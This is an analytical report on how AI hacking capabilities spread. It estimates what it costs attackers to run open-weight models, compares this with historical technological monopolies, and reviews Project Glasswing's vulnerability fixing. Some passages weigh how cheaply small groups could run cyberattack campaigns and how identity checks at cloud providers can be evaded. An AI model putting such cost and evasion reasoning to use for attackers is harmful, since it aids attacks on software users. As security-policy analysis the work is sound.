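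Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who worried most about people. Employees can reveal secrets without meaning to, in casual conversation or at conferences, and they take what they know with them when they leave. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The study's main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

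A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but stolen know-how can help with every model the thief trains afterwards. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for training, and a rival's cost of reaching a given capability is otherwise falling 3.8-fold a year. Learning the method would let the rival reach each later capability about six months sooner. The benefit would last until the rival would have found the method anyway, or until a better one replaced it.

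Without chips, data and skilled engineers, a thief who stole the methods for building a model could do little except sell them. These methods therefore matter most to states and large companies, while a small group would gain much more from stolen weights. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### The cost to research

Stronger security slows research, and the burden rises steeply towards the top of RAND's scale. For measures that protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at the first two levels and a noticeable one at the third. At level 4, staff would have to accept restrictions on travel, social media and remote work, and report some of their relationships. At level 5, they could work only at approved secure sites, perhaps with living quarters, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret groups. Separating groups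 in this way would be especially disruptive in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

Guarding weights disrupts daily work less, since most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. But at level 5, security takes priority over keeping a service running. For instance, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

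Slower research also shortens the time that a developer has exclusive access to a capability, because the developer reaches new capabilities later while its rivals may continue at the same speed. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and stricter security slows its research by 20%. After a year, it has lost 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would eliminate the whole six-month lead, the stricter security makes up for this delay only if it lowers the chance of a theft that year by at least 40 percentage points.

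That calculation includes only time. If the stolen model could help someone cause a catastrophe, preventing a much smaller chance of theft could justify the delay. It also counts slower progress only as a loss, although society has more time to prepare for capabilities that nobody has yet if the leader moves more slowly.

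## The cost of running a model once its weights are public

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights still needs computers to run them. The leading open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so in practice running one means renting or buying a server with eight large chips. That cost hardly matters to someone who wants to try one attack, but it matters more to a small group that wants to run many attacks at once or keep going for months.

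### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The space they take up is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so storing each weight less precisely saves space.

| Model | Two bytes per weight | One byte | Half a byte (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (about 750 billion weights) | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB |
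| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of this memory, and one with eight of the newer B300s has 2,304 GB. GLM-5.2 therefore fits on the H200 server at one byte per weight. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends this set-up in its guide *GLM-5.2* (2026). At two bytes per weight, the model needs eight B300s or several servers, according to SGLang's *GLM-5.2*. Kimi K3 is too big for either server uncompressed, but Moonshot already distributes it in 4-bit form. AMD calculates that this version fits on eight of its MI355X chips, which have about as much memory as B300s.

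The chips also have to hold the text the model is working on. An H200 server running GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight has room for about 500,000 tokens of text, and compressing most of the weights to 4 bits makes room for a million. Hugging Face's page for one compressed version, *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, reports no measurable loss of quality on tests of reasoning, long texts and tool use. Those results come from the people offering the compressed version, but if the results are right, a small group loses very little quality by using it.

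Moonshot recommends far more hardware for Kimi K3, at least 64 chips for production use, according to the hosting company Northflank. That recommendation is for businesses with many customers, and Moonshot has not published the minimum needed to run the model at all.

Some people hope to avoid expensive chips. Kimi K3 is divided into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for each token, so it needs a lot of memory but relatively little computation. A user's post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes keeping most of the weights in an older server's ordinary memory instead of buying a cluster for over $100,000. Ordinary memory is much slower, so this would suit someone who has few requests and can wait a long time for responses.

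### Renting the server

On November 24, 2026, renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At that price, eight would cost $57.52 an hour, or about $1,400 a day. Buying is much harder for a small group. Even the older H100 costs $25,000 or more, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so eight would cost at least $200,000, not including the rest of the machine.

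Rental prices vary a lot between sellers. Spheron (2026), a cloud provider, charged $44.16 an hour for a server with eight H200s at the end of October. Thunder Compute (2026) found list prices for a B300 that month ranging from $7.10 to $17.80 an hour, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported an index price of $10.85 in late November. Eight B300s could therefore cost from about $57 to $142 an hour.

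Hardware rents have also been rising recently. The price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, but a B300 now costs 58% more than the $4.55 an hour it cost in November 2025. Nvidia said in November that customers were renewing long leases on its older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

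### What one attack costs

AISI compared the cost of running closed and open-weight models in its simulated attack on a company network. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro did not get as far through the attack as the other models.

AISI's prices for shorter hacking tasks are a fairer comparison, because they cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. Tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, so the savings on hard tasks could differ.

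All these figures use the prices that the models' developers advertise, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies. AISI warns that real compute costs may vary. For example, a developer might sell access below cost to attract customers.

An attacker who wants privacy may also pay more than the advertised price, which is low partly because many customers share each server. A run that takes ten hours on a private server with eight B300s would cost $575, and the attacker would need to keep 12 or 13 runs going on it at once to bring the cost of each down to $46. Most people who are serious about an attack could afford even $575.

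### How quickly the price falls

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. They calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, using data from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. On a science benchmark, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7 for the lowest-scoring group.

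Epoch AI had also found large falls, but in the price per token. That measure can exaggerate the savings, because reasoning models use many more tokens to answer the same question.

Some of the fall in price comes from companies competing for customers, which doesn't reduce costs for someone running a private copy. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall, due to better algorithms, was about threefold a year.

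If algorithms still improve at that rate, a 58% rise in rents would mean that the cost of running a model fell only 1.9-fold over the past year. A tenfold fall would then take 3.6 years, compared with 12 to 17 months at the faster rates. But the prices customers pay seem to be falling faster. Eastmoney reports that they were still falling in November, and DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports that the cost of tokens has fallen by nearly 60% since May. The DoNews item is machine-written, so its figure needs confirmation.

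### When a gaming card is enough

A group that owns its hardware doesn't have to rent from anyone. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long models that run on one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, take to match the performance of frontier models. The average lag was 6.3 months on a broad index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a measure based on people's comparisons of the models' answers.

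The RTX 5090 has about 30 GB of memory. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights and set aside room for 8,000 tokens of text, which left space for a model with about 40 billion weights. Eight thousand tokens is enough for a short conversation but not for a long attack, in which a model has to keep track of everything it has tried. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens in a single answer. By the same arithmetic, setting aside room for 20,000 tokens would reduce the largest model that fits to about 25 billion weights.

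Epoch AI also warned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer. But people with gaming graphics cards can run somewhat larger models if they accept slower or worse answers.

Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated the study, and more recent evidence suggests a longer lag. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer in mid-2026 predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by about late 2027, and called this forecast conservative. In CAISI's tests across all subjects, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025. If the forecast is right, that level of ability will take about two years to reach a gaming card. The hobbyist site The AI Bench (2026) described an $8,500 machine with two RTX 5090s as the best home set-up in June 2026, but the model it could run had 122 billion weights, about a sixth as many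 as GLM-5.2. The site still recommended cloud services for frontier work.

Epoch AI's finding may still hold for answering short questions. For long hacking tasks, a lag of more than a year seems more likely, although nobody appears to have measured that lag.

### What extra spending buys

A model often does better when it can work for longer, so the price of a single run understates the advantage of having money. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises AISI tests from March 2026 in which Opus 4.6 completed, on average, 9.8 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack under the normal limit and 15.6 when allowed to run longer. Its best single run reached step 22. Two groups with the same weights can therefore have quite different capabilities if one can afford more inference compute.

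A group with more money can also make more attempts. If each run costs $46 and has an independent 5% chance of success, a single run will probably fail, but 45 runs, costing $2,070, have a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attackers would do worse if early failures alerted the target. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

However, the returns on extra spending diminish. Gundlach and colleagues cite research in which benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in spending raises the score by about the same amount. Extra spending may also achieve nothing if the model lacks a necessary skill. That may be why GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack, though AISI could not confirm this.

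A poorer group can also wait for prices to fall. If the price of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year, a group with a tenth of the money can afford the same result 12 to 17 months later.

### From one attempt to a team of agents

RAND classified attackers by the resources they have for one operation, and its classes are useful for seeing whom these costs stop. The table shows what each budget would buy if the attacker spent all of it on inference.

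| Budget | Runs of 100 million tokens at $46 | Private server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (amateur) | 21 | 17 hours |
| $10,000 (professional) | 217 | 7 days |
| $1 million (criminal group) | About 21,700 | 2 years |
| $10 million (ordinary state operation) | About 217,000 | 20 servers for a year |

Cost is no longer much of a barrier to a single attempt. Even an amateur could afford several runs, and the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built cost roughly $1,000 each. Advice costs even less, since a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each would use only a tenth as many tokens as one of AISI's runs. The price of inference therefore offers almost no protection against a model guiding a novice through making a weapon.

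A sustained campaign is harder for an individual to fund. A private server costs about $41,000 for 30 days, which a successful criminal group could easily afford but most lone attackers could not. A lone attacker could instead pay a hosting company by the token, but that company would be able to see the requests.

The barrier is highest for large teams of agents. A hundred servers for a month would cost about $4.1 million, and the attacker would first have to find 800 available chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. States and the largest companies can get this much compute, but small groups generally can't. This unequal access could also help defenders. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.5 million an hour, more than the hundred servers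 would cost for a month.

This protection weakens as prices fall. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the $4.1 million operation would cost $41,000 in two to three years. At the 1.9-fold annual decline implied by recent rental prices, reaching that cost would take about seven years.

### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

Most small groups would have to rent chips, so the companies that rent them out could check who their customers are and what they do with the chips. At present, these companies often ask very little. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises B300s and other chips by the hour, with no contract and a set-up time of about 90 seconds.

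A provider's ability to monitor how customers use a model depends on the service it sells. A company that hosts an open-weight model and charges by the token receives every request, so it can filter requests and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that rents out whole servers knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not what the model is writing.

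According to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the US chip rule of November 2026 sets a precedent for checking customers because it depends on where a customer is headquartered. The Business Times reports that banks have started pressing clients for details of who uses their chips.

But providers can find out where a company has its headquarters more easily than they can recognise a criminal. A group running GLM-5.2 needs only one server, so its order would look like one from any small software company. It could also use a false identity or a reseller, as many buyers of Claude access do, and it needs to find only one careless provider among many. The company behind the B300 index tracks more than 200 data-centre businesses, and some of those in Asia are now looking for customers to replace Chinese ones.

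Checks on customers would work better against large teams of agents. Relatively few providers can supply 800 chips at once, and during a shortage they can easily replace a suspicious customer they turn away. For a single server, identity checks would mainly leave a record for investigators to follow after an attack. Inspecting what customers run would catch more, but it would remove the confidentiality that leads many businesses to choose open-weight models.

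Any such checkpoint also stops working for a given capability once a model with that capability can run on a gaming card, because shops sell gaming cards to anyone. The mid-2026 forecast is that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one around late 2027.

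## How long earlier technological monopolies lasted

Nobody can yet check today's forecasts of how soon AI capabilities will spread, but the outcomes of similar forecasts about older technologies are known. Most American officials and scientists in the 1940s expected the US monopoly on the atomic bomb to last longer than it did. By contrast, China was forecast to need ten years to start producing a British jet engine, and it took more than 25 years longer than that.

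### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first US test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led much of America's wartime research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. They reasoned that a free country could not keep the secret for long, according to *The Manhattan Project*, another online history. Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) told Truman that April that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the monopoly would almost certainly not last indefinitely. After the bombing of Japan, the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project gave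 Stimson a range of four to twenty years, according to a 1945 memorandum in State Department records, and the monopoly lasted about four.

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many individual forecasts. The table adds those of the CIA and its predecessor. If a forecaster gave a number of years, the table counts them from the date of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted first Soviet bomb | Error |
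|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 | Nearly 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
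| Intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | Up to 4 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | Over 2 years too late |
| CIA | August 24, 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable | Nearly 4 years too late |

The forecasts did not improve as the Soviet test approached. The CIA issued the last one in the table five days before the test. Many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948. They also meant different things by "having a bomb", such as knowing how to make one, testing one or building up a stockpile.

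People with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew how much industry the bomb had required, and he did not think the war-damaged Soviet economy could supply it. In September 1945 he estimated that, even with a major effort, the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five for the industrial work. Many of his physicists had met Soviet physicists before the war and thought them just as capable.

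The Air Force correctly predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb, according to *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog summary of Gordin's book. But the Air Force was responsible for delivering nuclear weapons and had an interest in predicting an early Soviet bomb, so its success is weak evidence that it had a better method.

### Why the forecasts were too long

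Uranium was the largest source of error. The United States and Britain had set up a trust to buy the world's supply, and Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* that the trust's member nations controlled 97% of the output of countries then producing uranium. That figure left out deposits that were not yet being mined. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about, using ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium.

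*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports that a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have needed less than nine months to produce the 500 tons that the American plutonium programme used. The reports should have warned the analysts, but they trusted prewar geological surveys instead and concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly.

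In June 1947 American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just reached the point the United States had reached in December 1942, when its first reactor started. The Americans had needed 31 more months to test a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. American experience was a good guide to how long the remaining work would take, but the analysts placed the starting point half a year too late.

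Espionage also saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Soviet physicists had concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which is extremely hard to make. They discovered their mistake in 1943, after spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave them a detailed design for the plutonium bomb.

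Without spies, the first Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. That is close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had predicted, and British intelligence had forecast January 1951. None of the forecasts Gordin collected explicitly allowed for espionage, so espionage may account for much of the error in the more accurate ones, but it can account for only a small part of the error in Groves's.

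Stolen documents could not replace raw materials. The head of the Soviet programme thought that captured German uranium had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Ord estimates that all the spying saved a similar amount of time.

Hiroshima also showed the Soviet Union that a bomb would work. Before 1945, a government that funded a bomb project risked spending a fortune on something impossible. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing. The United States could not use the bomb and keep its feasibility secret. Its earlier secrecy had already given Soviet scientists a clue, because they noticed that the names of leading American physicists were disappearing from the journals.

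Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified the obstacles that would slow the Soviet Union down, including the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry, but underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them. Stalin could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, and he took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe. Stimson had warned in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that excluding the Soviet Union would almost certainly provoke "feverish activity" to build its own bomb.

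### The hydrogen bomb and later nuclear powers

The second American monopoly, on the hydrogen bomb, was shorter. The United States tested this bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion in 1953 and what Ord calls its first true fusion bomb in 1955, so the monopoly lasted one year or three, depending on which Soviet test counts.

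| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

China took three years to get from a fission bomb to a fusion bomb, while the United States took seven. A country that had the scientists, factories and fissile material for a fission bomb already had much of what it needed for a fusion bomb.

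Nuclear weapons are difficult to build, and more than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have them. Gordin notes that none of the later countries built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although they all knew a bomb was possible and the basic physics had long been public.

The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium, accounted for 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4%. A country that obtained the complete design would therefore have avoided only a small part of the cost. Enriching uranium has since become easier, because small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed centrifuges that Ord describes as about 50 times more efficient than earlier methods.

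Countries such as Germany and Japan could probably build nuclear weapons but have chosen to rely on alliances and treaties, so the small number of nuclear powers reflects politics as well as technical difficulty.

### Machinery, porcelain and encryption

Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home for more than a century. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers in 1718 and later banned exports of many textile machines. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. By 1784 a mill near Düsseldorf was using the design, and in 1790 Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, got similar machines running in Rhode Island.

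British technology spread abroad mainly through people. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that foreigners who bought British machines or designs often still needed experienced workers. The government struggled to stop either the workers or the machines from leaving. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about the historian David Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance for it. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843, more than 50 years after Slater's machines started running.

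Chinese potters kept a lead for much longer. They had been making true porcelain for about a thousand years when Johann Friedrich Böttger, working for the ruler of Saxony, first produced it in Europe in 1708. European buyers had owned fine Chinese pieces for centuries, but they could learn little from a finished bowl about which clay to use or how to fire it. The secret spread sooner within East Asia, where Japanese potters had learned it by the early 1600s. Saxony then tried to keep a monopoly by confining its workers in a castle at Meissen, but by 1719, nine years after the Meissen factory opened, a defector was making porcelain in Vienna.

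Encryption software spread fastest. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only with short 40-bit keys. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for about three years but could not retrieve the copies. The underlying mathematics was already public. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United States lifted most of the controls in 2000.

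The export controls on encryption barely delayed anyone determined to get strong encryption, but they left some ordinary users less secure, because American companies shipped weakened versions of web browsers to other countries. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old weak keys.

### Jet engines and chipmaking machines

China's experience with jet engines shows how long a monopoly can last when the skill is hard to pass on. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to produce its Spey engine. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that people expected production to start in about ten years, but China did not produce a fully Chinese version until 2013, 37 years after the sale.

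China also bought Russian engines, reverse-engineered one of them and stole manufacturing secrets from Western companies. Yet Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, according to Holderness and colleagues, whose data run to about 2022. Many of the engineers lacked know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work, and the factories depended on imported machine tools to make the most complex parts.

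Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate as their complexity has grown. They contrast China's trouble building fighter jets with Imperial Germany's success in building a rival to the British battleship Dreadnought within about three years. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that they give little attention to the arms trade, and that governments use export controls because the technical barriers are not high enough on their own. The Spey engine is good evidence for Gilli and Gilli's argument, since China took so long to produce it even with the seller's help.

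Both technical and legal barriers limit access to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate the light but had not made a working chip. One obstacle is the optical system, whose mirrors take the German company Zeiss months to make.

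The Chinese government wants working chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. At that pace, China would reach commercial chips in 2043, though it has the advantage of knowing that the method works. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Building one machine would not end ASML's advantage in volume. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that even for the older kind of lithography, Chinese production is stuck at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

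The restrictions may also have given China a reason to try. The US government intervened to stop a Chinese chipmaker from buying an EUV machine it had ordered in 2018. Five years later, ASML's chief executive at the time warned that export controls would force China to develop the technology itself, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

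In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. Six months later, in August, two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, ended OpenAI's exclusivity by releasing a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI completed its staged release in November, nearly nine months after the announcement, by publishing the full GPT-2.

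GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how long others took to match it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but kept it private. After 23 months, Meta released OPT-175B, which Cottier considers about as good as GPT-3, but researchers needed Meta's approval to download it. Cottier was 90% confident that by November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3, nobody had released a clearly better model that anyone could download. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023. A comparable model was therefore available to another lab after seven months, to approved researchers after 23 months, and to anyone else after almost three years.

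Cottier thinks the cost of compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. By these estimates, the cost fell nearly threefold a year, close to the slower rate in the earlier illustration of how long a small group waits, though this is based on only two models.

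DeepMind and Google already had the computers and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but in Cottier's view they were held back because they did not realise how useful it would be. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up its rivals more than anything else did. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its findings, another developer would have discovered either a comparable model or the scaling laws behind it about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

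### Comparing the durations

| Technology and first holder | Time until the first rival | Time until others |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States | 4 years | Britain 7, China 19 |
| Hydrogen bomb, United States | 1 or 3 years | Britain 5, China 15 |
| Arkwright's spinning machine, Britain | 15 years | United States 21 |
| Porcelain in Europe, Saxony | 9 years | |
| Commercial EUV chipmaking, ASML | Over 7 years so far | |
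| GPT-2, OpenAI | 6 months | Official weights 9 months |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | 7 months | Public weights 23 to 33 months |

An average of these figures would mean little, because there are only a few cases and historians have studied them for being important or dramatic. Historians seldom write about a secret that nobody else wanted, or one that a rival matched within weeks. ASML's monopoly has also not ended, so nobody knows its full length.

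The measured length of a monopoly also depends partly on the chosen start and end dates. ASML's lead is over seven years if counted from the first commercial chips, but ASML had a working prototype 18 years before those chips. One Soviet test ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, but it did not give the Soviet Union a large stockpile or a way to deliver bombs to American cities.

### What made monopolies last

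Scarce physical inputs protected the atomic bomb better than secrecy did, but anyone who copies an AI model's weights needs only a server to run them. Training a model is more like making fissile material, because it takes large numbers of chips that few companies can produce. But that barrier is falling much faster than it did for fissile material. If training costs fall 3.8-fold a year, the rate used earlier, they would take about three years to match the 50-fold saving from centrifuges. Forecasters who estimate a rival's progress from its known stock of chips could also repeat the CIA's mistake with uranium.

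Tacit skill, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down, did the most to protect jet engines. It gives model weights almost no protection, because the file already contains what the training team achieved. Someone who steals a jet engine still has to learn to manufacture another, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them perfectly for almost nothing, as people did with PGP. Training a model does take skill, but Cottier estimated that a group with $10 million for compute would need about four people with two years' experience to reproduce GPT-3. An engine industry needs far more expertise than that, and experts can change employers, as Slater did.

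The rival's motivation is harder to measure. Stalin and the Chinese government both treated catching up as a national priority. AI developers hardly need government pressure, because a competitive model attracts customers and investors. Some also gain by publishing their weights, whereas a new nuclear power had strong reasons to keep its designs secret. This is probably one reason open-weight models now follow closed ones within months.

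Proof that a project is feasible shortens a monopoly most when rivals have the means to do the same but doubt that it is worth the money. DeepMind and Google were in that position before GPT-3. Proof shortens a monopoly much less when rivals lack the means, as with EUV machines. In AI, proof matters only to developers who train their own models. Each time a developer announces what a new model can do, it shows well-funded rivals that the investment can pay off. The developer could delay them by keeping the model secret, but then it could neither sell the model nor openly offer it to defenders.

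## What defenders have done with the time restriction gave them

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, is the best-documented case of defenders using exclusive access to prepare. The defenders found thousands of serious software flaws within weeks, but fixing the flaws and getting the fixes to users took much longer.

### Who got the model, and for how long

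The first 50 or so partners were mostly companies and nonprofits whose software many others depend on. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to Just Security. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

The 150 organisations that Anthropic invited on June 2 were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). It also wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public, but with safeguards that restricted much of the model's hacking ability.

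Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, 20 weeks after Mythos Preview appeared. The water and power companies invited in June therefore had at most 12 weeks before its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats GLM-5.3 as an openly available model comparable to Mythos Preview, although it trails by six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months.

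### From flaws found to flaws fixed

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

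These organisations could fix their own code. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and no one had yet dealt with most of the flaws it found there.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
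| Reported to maintainers, including up to 175 unchecked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

People had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was and write a report before a maintainer could start on a fix. The fix then took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to scan their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

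In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on his blog, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Ordinary practice partly explains both, since researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days so that its maintainers can fix it and users can update, and Anthropic was still early in that period.

But progress was still slow after the 90 days. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the programme. Of 26,153 suspected flaws of all severities, about a tenth had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data about vulnerabilities, but the counts come from Anthropic's records.

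By early June, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If that number rose to 421 in about 12 weeks, they were fixing about 27 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need nearly three years to fix the roughly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected its scans to confirm, or more than eight years using the ledger's lower figure. Both estimates are rough, partly because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, but both are far longer than 20 weeks.

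Some of these flaws are more urgent than others. Among the flaws for which the ledger gives both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A short list of the most important flaws would help maintainers more than a complete one.

### Whether defenders needed the restricted model

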